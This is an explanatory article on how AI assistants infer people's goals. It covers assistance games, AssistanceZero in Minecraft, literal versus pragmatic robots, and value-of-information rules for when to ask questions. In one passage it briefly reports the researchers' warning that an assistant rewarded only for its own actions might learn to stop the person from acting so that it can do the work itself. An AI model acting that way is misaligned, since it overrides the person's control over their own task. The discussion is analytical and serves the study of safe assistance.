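The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need bread. In one solution, they start with the tomatoes if they want soup and do nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich. Cutting bread would be more useful if they were alone, but it would leave the robot unsure which meal they want. Doing nothing shows the robot that they don't want soup.

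### An assistant for 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

These kitchens have only a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, but only the person can see the plan. The score rises by 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and falls by 1 for each mistake.

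PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, did badly at this. An assistant that doesn't know the plan makes many mistakes at first, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. The best version, which the researchers had changed to be rewarded only for its own actions, built 7% of the house. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because it might teach an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

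AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It uses a neural network with four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action
- the actions that look promising for the assistant
- the total reward still to come

The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the possible results of different actions before choosing one. It built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks a simulated person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

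The result depended on the model of the person used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. In two of them, the simulated person chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these was close to the Boltzmann model. Working alone, these two simulated builders finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that imitated recordings of five real players and added some planning.

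Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three different helpers. They rated each helper's helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving an average of 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, 3.1 to AssistanceZero and 4.0 to an experienced human player. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed them. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one.

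This is good evidence that an assistant can cope with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because the model of the person stayed fixed while the assistant learned. The method finds a good response to the way people already play, but it doesn't find ways they could teach the assistant better.

### When no action can correct a literal assistant

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a simple task in which a literal assistant can leave the person with no way to get what they want. A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks and have already stacked one block on another. The person will place the third block and the robot will place the fourth. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape they want.

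Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place either block first, so a literal robot expects a side block from them half of the time. Suppose the robot's belief in "wide" is b before the person moves. If the person places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

belief in "wide" = b / (b + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot will add a second side block only if this belief is more than 0.5, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the robot completes the tall shape wherever the person puts their block. If they put it on the side, the robot's belief rises only to 0.33, so it puts the last block on top. If they put it on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds a side block.

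Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes the person never makes a mistake. A lower β would leave the robot's belief even further below 0.5. A ceiling like this exists whenever all the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another. But the conclusion depends on the person having only these two moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out stranger moves, such as placing a block far away, which they expect would make a robot lose confidence and stop. The person also can't say what they want.

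A pragmatic robot can escape the ceiling by asking how someone would act if they were dealing with a literal robot. Suppose that this imaginary literal robot follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so that it sometimes picks the option it thinks is worse. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1. With b = 0.2, the expected total from the last two blocks is:

| The person wants | If they place a side block | If they place a top block |
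|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

For someone working alone who wants the tall shape, the two moves are equally good. When that person works with the literal robot, the top block is better because it removes all doubt about the goal, which makes the robot less likely to make a mistake. The pragmatic robot therefore expects a top block from anyone who wants the tall shape, and takes a side block to mean "wide". As the person's rationality level rises, the pragmatic robot's belief in "wide" after a side block approaches 1, whatever b was.

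This only works if the person is careful. With b = 0.2, the pragmatic robot's belief after a side block reaches 0.71 if the person's β is 5, but only 0.31 if β is 1, which is too low to change what the robot does. The reasoning also relies on the imaginary robot making mistakes. If that robot always picked the option it rated highest, both moves would earn 2 for someone who wants the tall shape, and the side block would no longer be a clear signal. Few people would work through this reasoning while building with blocks. They might still arrive at the same code because "top means tall" is the obvious choice, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test their method with people.

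They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible solution in what they call *action-separable* games, where every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. The pair then do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along. The office-supplies game isn't action-separable, because the person has only three moves for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the signal reduces their reward by 0.02.

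### Should an assistant expect people to teach it?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a literal assistant is the safer choice when it is unclear whether people are teaching. They prove that the four possible pairs always rank in this order, although some may tie:

1. Pedagogic person, pragmatic assistant
2. Pedagogic person, literal assistant
3. Literal person, literal assistant
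4. Literal person, pragmatic assistant

A pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a pedagogic person does at least as well with it as with a literal assistant. With a literal assistant, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, or they wouldn't be teaching it successfully. A literal person, in turn, does best with a literal assistant. So misjudging the person does less harm if the assistant is literal.

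The block-building task shows why. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The robot then builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Everyone is literal | Everyone is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 40% | 0% |

The literal robot always fails people who want the wide shape, and the pragmatic robot never fails them. But half of the literal people who want the tall shape start with a side block, which the pragmatic robot mistakes for a signal that they want the wide one.

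Milli and Dragan tested their argument on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier study. The participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal, and each of three colours was either safe or lost them points. Some participants were paid only for their own score. Others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and also earned a bonus based on the learner's score. A simulated robot then tried to work out which colours were safe.

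A pragmatic robot learning from literal people did worse than a literal robot learning from people who were trying to teach, as the theory predicts. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot also did at least as well as the pragmatic one, which the theory doesn't predict. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers, so real people must teach differently from the model.

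Part of the reason is that some of the people who were supposed to teach didn't. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal one for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

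Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. In their example, three people have goal A and six have goal B, and a third of each group takes an action that fits both goals. A model with these proportions right gives each goal a probability of 0.5 after the action. A model that wrongly assumes two thirds of the people with goal B take the action gives B a probability of 0.67, which is closer to the truth, since two of the three people who took it had goal B. The wrong model does better only because its error offsets another one, the assumption in both models that the two goals are equally common. If both models had correctly treated B as twice as common, the accurate one would have done better.

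Simulations by Malik and colleagues also suggest that how the person behaves can matter more than how the assistant interprets it. With four recipes, a person and a robot made the right dish this often:

| The person | Robot that expects teaching | Robot that expects literal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann errors | 96% | 97% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
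| Literal, Boltzmann errors | 36% | 38% |

Both robots in the table assume that the person makes no mistakes. A literal robot that assumed Boltzmann errors reached only about 75% with a pedagogic person.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot, knowing which one expected them to teach. The pragmatic robot did clearly better only with five recipes, the hardest case, although 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If people teach whether or not the robot expects it, a pragmatic robot is less risky. But 10 of the participants had a technical background, and each task lasted only two steps.

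Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that people's control over the result matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is wrong. In the block-building task, the literal robot is wrong less often when everyone is literal, but the people it fails can't do anything about it.

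Whether the pragmatic robot is more accurate than the literal one depends on b and on t, the share of people who teach. The pragmatic robot fails when a literal person who wants the tall shape starts with a side block, which happens in (1 − t) × (1 − b) / 2 of cases. If b is below 1/3, the literal robot fails in b of cases. The pragmatic robot is then more accurate if more than half of people teach when b is 0.2, or more than about 78% when b is 0.1. If b is above 1/3, the two robots make the same choices, so they are equally accurate.

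t is fixed in these figures, but people can learn. Someone who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one from a pragmatic robot can start with a top block next time. Learning doesn't help someone who wants the wide shape from a literal robot, because neither move will get it.

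## When is a question worth more than acting at once?

In the block-building task, the robot had no way to ask which shape the person wanted. If it could ask, and it gave "wide" a probability of 0.2, a truthful answer would stop it from building the wrong shape one time in five. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how bad the wrong shape is and how much the person minds answering.

In general, an assistant should ask if

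average over answers of (best expected reward after that answer) − cost of asking > best expected reward now

To judge whether a question is worth asking, the assistant works out what it would do after each possible answer and weights the results by how likely each answer is. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this rule into REVOIR, an assistant that runs on a language model. REVOIR keeps a few guesses about what the user wants, each weighted by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer under each guess, updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks only if it estimates that asking the best question would be better than acting at once.

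### Why a free answer can't hurt on average

Suppose that asking does not reduce the reward. If the assistant assigns probability p to "fast", the fast ticket has an expected reward of p and the cheap one has an expected reward of 1 − p. Plotted against p, these are straight lines, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other falling from 1 to 0. The assistant buys the ticket with the higher expected reward, so its own expected reward follows a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

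An answer changes the assistant's belief, but under Bayes' rule the possible new beliefs average to the old one. At p = 0.73, an answer as reliable as the first ticket raises the belief to 0.88 with probability 0.61 and lowers it to 0.5 with probability 0.39, so the average is still 0.73.

Suppose a straight line joins the points on the V at the two new beliefs. At the old belief, the height of this line is the average reward from acting after the answer, and the height of the V is the reward from acting now. A straight line between two points on a V never passes below it, so the answer can't lower the average reward. A curve with this property is called *convex*. The highest of any number of straight lines is also convex, so the argument works for any number of tickets.

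If both new beliefs are on the same arm of the V, the line runs along that arm and the answer is worth nothing. An answer is therefore valuable only if it might change what the assistant does. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also counts it as a benefit when an answer changes what the assistant has permission to do, so "Shall I pay for it?" may be worth asking even when the reply is predictable.

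I. J. Good published the general proof in 1967, about forty years after Frank Ramsey proved a special case in a note later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reduces Good's proof to one comparison. Someone who acts now must pick one option for all cases and can get at most the highest average value of any single option, while someone who waits for the answer can pick the best option in each case, and the average of those best values is never smaller.

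The proof depends on several conditions:

- The assistant must be free to ignore the answer, so the proof doesn't cover deferring.
- Asking must not change what the options are worth. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, you can read a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, but the summary spoils the novel. An assistant that asks someone to choose their own surprise present has the same problem.
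- Asking must not change the facts in question or provoke other people. A railway might raise a fare because the assistant enquired about it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to someone's learning can leave people worse off.
- The assistant must start from probabilities that add up to 1, update them by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. If it would do the same thing whatever the reply, asking is pointless.
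- Its model of how people answer must be right.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the assistant correctly gives "fast" a probability of 0.73 but thinks the traveller's answers are right 95% of the time (β = 3), when the true rate is 55% (β = 0.2). It will follow whichever answer the traveller gives, so the traveller will get the right ticket 55% of the time instead of 73%. Even a free question makes the traveller worse off by 0.18, although the assistant expected a gain of 0.22. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) makes the same distinction for anyone who doesn't follow Bayes' rule, since information may have positive value only from their own perspective.

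Language models raise another difficulty, because the proof assumes that the assistant chooses from the same options before and after the answer. REVOIR instead generates new candidate actions each time, and these could be worse than the old ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues limit the damage with a second proof. If rewards span a range D, and each of K candidates has at least a 1 − δ chance of coming within ε of the best action, the expected shortfall is at most

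ε + (D − ε) × δᴷ

With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.53 for one candidate, which could eliminate the benefit of most questions about trains. With five candidates, it is 0.08.

### What an answer is worth to the traveller

After one fast ticket, acting now has an expected loss of 1 − p, which Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call expected regret in *Act or Clarify?*. An answer that is always correct removes this loss, so it is worth 1 − p, the *expected value of perfect information*. No answer about which train the traveller prefers can be worth more, so if asking a question would itself cause a loss greater than 1 − p, the assistant can rule it out without considering how reliable the answer would be.

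The limit is lower if there is a safe option. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' examples, a bartender who doesn't know what a customer wants can list every drink. Our assistant might be able to buy a flexible ticket that is valid on both trains but leaves the traveller 0.1 worse off than the right ticket would. At p = 0.73, buying it earns 0.9 for certain, so a perfect answer is worth only 0.1 instead of 0.27.

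Real answers can be wrong. If an answer is right with probability r, the assistant should follow it over the earlier ticket only if r is greater than p. The answer is then worth r − p, and otherwise it is worth nothing.

| β for the first ticket | Belief in "fast" (p) | One perfect answer | One answer with β = 3 | One answer as noisy as the ticket | Two answers as noisy as the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
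| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |

When the answer is as noisy as the ticket, a reply of "cheap" exactly cancels the evidence from the ticket and returns the belief to 0.5. Both tickets then earn the same, so switching gains nothing.

Two such answers can change the decision, but only if both are "cheap". This happens if the traveller prefers the fast train and answers wrongly twice, or prefers the cheap one and answers correctly twice:

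p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The assistant then assigns probability p to "cheap", so switching tickets raises the expected reward from 1 − p to p, a gain of 2p − 1. Two answers are therefore worth p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Noisy past behaviour makes asking more useful because it leaves the assistant less sure of what the traveller wants, but the assistant also learns less from asking if the answers are noisy. When both are equally noisy, asking helps most at intermediate noise levels. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows towards infinity the assistant can tell what the traveller wants from the first ticket alone. The gain from two answers is largest, about 0.096, when β is around 1.3.

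### When the first question looks worthless

Suppose β is 1 for both the ticket and the answers, and each question lowers the total value by 0.05. An assistant that considers only one question at a time will value the first at 0 and buy the fast ticket.

The assistant could do better by planning for a possible second question. There is a 61% chance that the first answer is "fast", in which case it buys the fast ticket. If the answer is "cheap", its belief that the fast ticket is right falls to 0.5. A second answer would then raise its chance of buying the right ticket from 0.5 to 0.73, a gain well above the cost of asking. Under this plan, the assistant asks an average of 1.39 questions, which cost 0.07 in total and raise its chance of buying the right ticket by 0.091.

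*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains why the one-step calculation is common anyway. An exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations, which is usually impractical, so designers make the *myopic* assumption that there will be only one more observation. REVOIR also calculates only one step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

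Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that an extra observation isn't always worth less than the one before, because it can take several observations to justify changing an action. If returns always diminished, the one-step rule would be safer, because choosing the best single observation each time would achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible value from a fixed number of observations.

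Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, met the same problem in a practical task, choosing settings for imaging machines. The one-step rule almost never tested a setting whose quality was very uncertain, even when that setting was likely to prove the best after enough measurements. Their "blinkered" method checks whether any number of repeated measurements of the same item would be worth their total cost. If so, it takes one measurement and recalculates.

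This method would help our assistant if questions cost 0.04 each, since two would cost 0.08 and gain 0.091. But at 0.05 each, two cost 0.10, so the method stops before asking the first. It misses the plan above because it counts the full cost of the second question, which the assistant usually wouldn't need to ask.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a question can also be useful because it shows what to ask next. "Is this trip for work?" may not settle which train to book, but the answer tells the assistant whether to ask about the employer's rules on fares. Repeating the same question is often less useful than these calculations suggest, because the same misunderstanding can recur.

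### When the traveller can correct a mistake

The assistant can also learn by buying a ticket and seeing whether the traveller objects. If the traveller always notices a wrong ticket, and correcting it makes them worse off by k, then the expected loss from buying now is (1 − p) × k. If the traveller's answer to a question would be perfect, asking is worthwhile only if it makes them worse off by less than that amount.

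| If the assistant buys the wrong ticket | Expected loss, β = 1 | Expected loss, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller is stuck with it and loses 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| The traveller always exchanges it, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The traveller notices half the time and exchanges it, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| The traveller misses a wedding and loses 20 | 5.4 | 0.95 |

Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. With β = 1, the assistant should ask unless the traveller is sure to notice the mistake and can exchange the ticket cheaply, but with β = 3 it should ask only if a mistake could make the traveller miss a wedding.

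REVOIR includes the value of a possible correction when it estimates the value of acting, and in simulated conversations it asked fewer questions when users could correct it. It assumes that the chance of a correction is 1 minus the weight on its leading guess, which is convenient but doesn't account for whether the user would notice the error. A correction may also reveal less than an answer. If the user rejects a train without naming another, the assistant can identify the right one when there were only two options, but still has nine candidates when there were ten.

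### When there is no going back

A small risk of an irreversible mistake adds up over many decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calculates the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step. If every decision has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely is about 37%.

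Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees rely on trying everything, which doesn't work when some errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant can learn safely if it can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. As the assistant makes more decisions, the fraction on which it asks for help and its average loss per decision both shrink towards zero. The result depends on similar-looking situations calling for similar actions.

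In a long task, an assistant may gradually lose the chance to benefit from an answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose this limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

They define C(t) as the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. Taken literally, this definition makes an answer worthless after the first action if that action depended on it, even if almost all the work lies ahead. The limit makes more sense if C(t) is the share of the whole task that the assistant can no longer change. If that share is 60%, an answer is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start.

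They also measured the effect by giving AI agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing part later. In one set of short tasks, the agents didn't know exactly what they were supposed to produce. Without this information, they succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases. This rose to 78% when they received it after 10% of the expected number of actions. The rate was 50% after 30% of the actions and 39% after 70%, when the information no longer helped. These figures come from at most 28 combinations of task and model.

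### Waiting for the answer

The cost of a question includes more than the time it takes to answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the interruption, the effort of answering and the delay while the task waits. If the person has a probability a of being available in each period, an agent with nothing else to do will wait 1/a periods on average, so the expected cost is

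interruption + answering + (delay per period) / a

With a = 0.5 and every other number equal to 1, a question costs 4, half of which is delay.

In their main example, an agent is buying supplies for a manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can ask, or it can spend one period searching earlier orders at a cost of 0.1, with a 50% chance of finding the answer. If it asks first, it can search while the manager is busy and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. With the same costs as above, the expected totals, including delays, are:

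| Other work the agent still has to do | Search first, then ask if necessary | Ask first, search while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with other work should ask sooner, because it can do that work while the manager answers but not while it searches. However, when the agent asks first, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

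### When the assistant overestimates β

Suppose the traveller's answers are always correct and being asked a question leaves the traveller worse off by 0.1. If the assistant assumes β = 3 for the first ticket, it estimates that an answer is worth 0.05 and doesn't ask. If β is really 1, the answer would have been worth 0.27, so not asking leaves the traveller worse off by 0.17 on average. If β is really 0.2, the average loss is 0.35.

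Guessing β too low is again the safer mistake. If the assistant assumes β = 0.2 when it is really 3, it asks a question that carries a penalty of 0.1 and gains 0.05, for a net loss of 0.05. An unnecessary question can never lose more than its penalty, but the loss from failing to ask grows with the stakes.

More evidence can make the overconfident assistant even less likely to ask. After the traveller chooses a second fast ticket, an assistant that assumes β = 3 values a perfect answer at 0.002, but at β = 1 the answer is worth 0.12. If the assistant then takes over the booking, it sees no more of the traveller's choices, so it may never find out that it was wrong.

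An assistant that also overestimates the reliability of answers may ask too many questions instead. If it assumes β = 1 for both tickets and answers when the true value is 0.2, it estimates two answers to be worth 0.091 when they are worth only 0.025.

Overconfidence is also dangerous when someone else chooses which deals to offer the assistant. Suppose a seller offers a non-refundable pass for the fast train, which gains the traveller 1 if they prefer that train and loses them 9 if they don't. With β = 1 and one fast ticket as evidence, the correct probability that they prefer it is 0.73, and the pass loses 1.7 on average. An assistant that assumes β = 3 puts the probability at 0.95, expects a gain of 0.5 and buys the pass without asking. The seller can make the loss as large as they like by raising the stakes. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves that anyone whose beliefs become too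 extreme can be exploited in this way without limit, while someone who reacts too little to evidence cannot.

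## What should the assistant ask, and at what moment?

The ask-or-act rule compares acting now with asking the best available question, so the assistant needs questions to choose from. It could show the traveller two trains and ask which is better, watch the traveller book one journey, or draft a booking for the traveller to change or cancel. These options produce different kinds of evidence, and the assistant must estimate how much each would reveal about the same reward function.

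### One formula for four kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* provides a common scale by treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options. A reward function can score some options directly, such as two routes that a robot shows on a screen. The robot has to translate others, such as a push on its arm, into behaviour first. If ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c leads to, the Boltzmann model gives

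P(c | R) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / sum over all options d of exp(β × R(ψ(d)))

For a robot that is about to follow a planned route x, the four main kinds of feedback are:

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Probability of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: "y is better than z" | y or z | exp(β × R(y)) / (exp(β × R(y)) + exp(β × R(z))) |
| Demonstration of route y | Every possible route | exp(β × R(y)) / sum over all routes z of exp(β × R(z)) |
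| Correction: a push that changes x to y | Every possible push | exp(β × R(y)) / sum over all pushes of exp(β × R(route after that push)) |
| Stop, which changes x to s: x so far, then standing still | Stop the robot or do nothing | exp(β × R(s)) / (exp(β × R(s)) + exp(β × R(x))) |

To work out the route after a push, the robot bends its planned route smoothly through the point the person pushed it to. The person's options are explicit only in a comparison. In the other cases the robot has to assume what they were, and it can make the same mistake as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

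The formula shows what an assistant can learn from a stop command. Suppose our assistant puts a fast ticket in the basket and gives the traveller a minute to cancel. The ticket is worth 1 to the traveller if the fare is acceptable and −2 if it is too high, and having no ticket is worth 0. At β = 1, the traveller cancels 27% of the time if the fare is acceptable and 88% of the time if it is too high. If the assistant initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the fare being too high, a cancellation raises that probability to 0.77. If the traveller doesn't cancel, it falls to 0.14, provided that the traveller was looking.

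The same reasoning applies to instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The reasoning also applies to evidence that nobody meant to give. If a robot finds a spotless carpet next to a path, it can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet.

When several kinds of feedback are available, the person's choice between them is also evidence. A traveller who cancels the fast ticket when they could have swapped it for a cheap one may not want to travel at all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan tested this idea in a simulation where a person could either correct a robot's path near some lava or switch the robot off. The robot had lower regret when it took the unused option into account. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, this inference misled the robot, so they suggest leaving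 it out for people who don't choose the kind of feedback carefully.

### The most informative question can be useless

One way to choose a question is by its *information gain*, which is how much the assistant expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in bits:

H = −(sum over reward functions R of P(R) × log₂ P(R))

Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain and 1 when two reward functions are equally likely. A question's information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

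The same approach can choose between kinds of feedback. In simulations on grids of coloured squares, Jeon, Milli and Dragan let a robot request whichever kind of feedback it expected to rule out more reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out the most at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. The method in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) also starts with demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. However, the simulated people in the grid test never made mistakes, and demonstrations lose their advantage when β is low.

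Another way is to choose the question with the highest *decision value*, meaning its value of information for the coming decision. The two methods can pick different questions. Suppose the assistant has to book tomorrow's journey, and the traveller will answer one question correctly. The assistant gives "fast" a probability of 0.73, and booking the wrong train means a loss of 1. It has no idea whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, but booking the wrong seat means a loss of only 0.1.

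| Question | Information gain | Decision value for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or cheap train? | 0.84 bits | 0.27 |
| Window or aisle? | 1 bit | 0.05 |
| Beach or mountains next summer? | 1 bit | 0 |

An assistant that maximises information gain will ask about the seat or the summer holiday, even though an answer about the train is worth more than five times as much as one about the seat.

The decision value of an answer depends on which decisions the assistant counts. Suppose the traveller might want the fast train only because of tomorrow's meeting, but always wants the same kind of seat. The answer about the seat is then worth 5 over a hundred journeys. An assistant that can't predict its future decisions may have to use information gain as a rough substitute for decision value.

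Information gain also helps when the first of several questions looks worthless. If the traveller's answers about the train are as noisy as the ticket (β = 1), the first answer has a decision value of 0 but an information gain of 0.13 bits. An assistant that maximises information would ask the first question, and could then benefit from asking a second. But almost any relevant question has some information gain as long as the assistant has any doubt, so the assistant needs another rule for when to stop asking.

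### Questions that people can answer

A question can only reduce the assistant's uncertainty if the person can answer it reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that doesn't know how fast it should reach for a plate. The right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range if the person answered correctly, but people can't see the difference between the two speeds.

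They show that information gain already takes this into account, because it can be written as

information gain = assistant's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The second term is an average over the reward functions the person might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the assistant can't predict but the person can give confidently. Suppose the assistant starts from even odds about which of two options the traveller prefers, and β is 1:

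| Gap in reward between the options | Correct answers | Assistant's uncertainty | Traveller's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1 bit | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

If the answers are independent, thirty identical answers about a gap of 0.1 provide as much evidence as one answer about a gap of 3.

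The assistant can sometimes make a question easier by changing the options. For example, it could ask whether a traveller would pay €24 to arrive two hours earlier, instead of €1 to arrive five minutes earlier. The price per minute is the same. If each minute is worth the same to the traveller, and so is each euro, the difference in reward between paying and not paying is 24 times as large for the €24 offer, so the traveller is much less likely to give the wrong answer.

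Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with *volume removal*, a popular method that tries to rule out as many reward functions as possible with each question. They prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a useless question, one with two identical options. The method worked in practice only because the computer search for the highest-scoring question usually settled on a different one.

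In simulations, the robot learned faster when it chose questions by information gain, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers. Letting them answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. The researchers also tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

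The method relies on an accurate model of how people answer. If the assistant assumes β = 3 when β is really 1, it expects a question about a gap of 1 to provide 0.72 bits instead of 0.16. It will then ask questions that are too subtle and trust the answers too much.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question has a positive total. They prove that this rule is optimal for that objective, because earlier answers never make a later question more informative on average. But the objective doesn't measure whether the information is useful for the task. With a penalty of 0.5 bits per question, our assistant will ask about the summer holiday, even though the answer can't improve tomorrow's booking.

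Easy questions also have higher decision value, because an answer that is barely better than chance gives the assistant no reason to switch from the ticket it already favours.

### Making the dough before asking

Many robots collect all their feedback before they start a task. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) instead have the robot ask an occasional easy question while it works. Their method chooses both what to ask and when to ask it.

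Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues (2020) make a general case for this in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They compare assistants that use a single policy for learning and acting with systems that first learn a reward function and then act on it.

In their cooking example, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know whether the cook wants an apple, blueberry or cherry filling. The cook is busy elsewhere and can't answer yet. Every pie needs dough, so the robot makes the dough first, asks about the filling when the cook is available, and then finishes the pie.

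Suppose the dough takes three steps, filling and baking the pie take one step each, and the cook comes back after three steps. The robot finishes after five steps. If it had to know the full reward function before starting, it would finish after eight. If it guessed the filling, it would finish after five steps but make the wrong pie two times out of three.

The robot plans for each answer the cook might give, and it makes the dough first because that is the right first step in every case. It has no special rule for this. A robot that expects no further feedback after it starts can't plan this way.

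Waiting also lets the assistant find out which questions matter. In another example from Shah, Freire and colleagues, the robot might find worms in the apples without knowing whether the cook would want them in the compost or the rubbish. Suppose this happens with one pie in five, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. The average penalty per pie is 0.1 if the robot always asks in advance, but 0.02 if it asks only when it finds worms. This assumes the cook will still be there to answer.

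*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020) adds that people who give feedback before training do so when they know least about what would help the assistant. Once they have seen it work, they can respond to its mistakes.

An assistant that can ask at any time could still choose to ask everything first, so its best plan is at least as good as the best plan with separate phases. But it only gets this benefit if it can find that plan and its model of the person is right. For example, a robot that wrongly expects the cook to come back and answer its questions may be left with unfinished dough.

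### Why learn first anyway?

Planning takes much more computation when an assistant can ask questions along the way than when it has already settled on a reward function, because it needs a plan for every possible sequence of answers. With ten questions and three possible answers to each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences.

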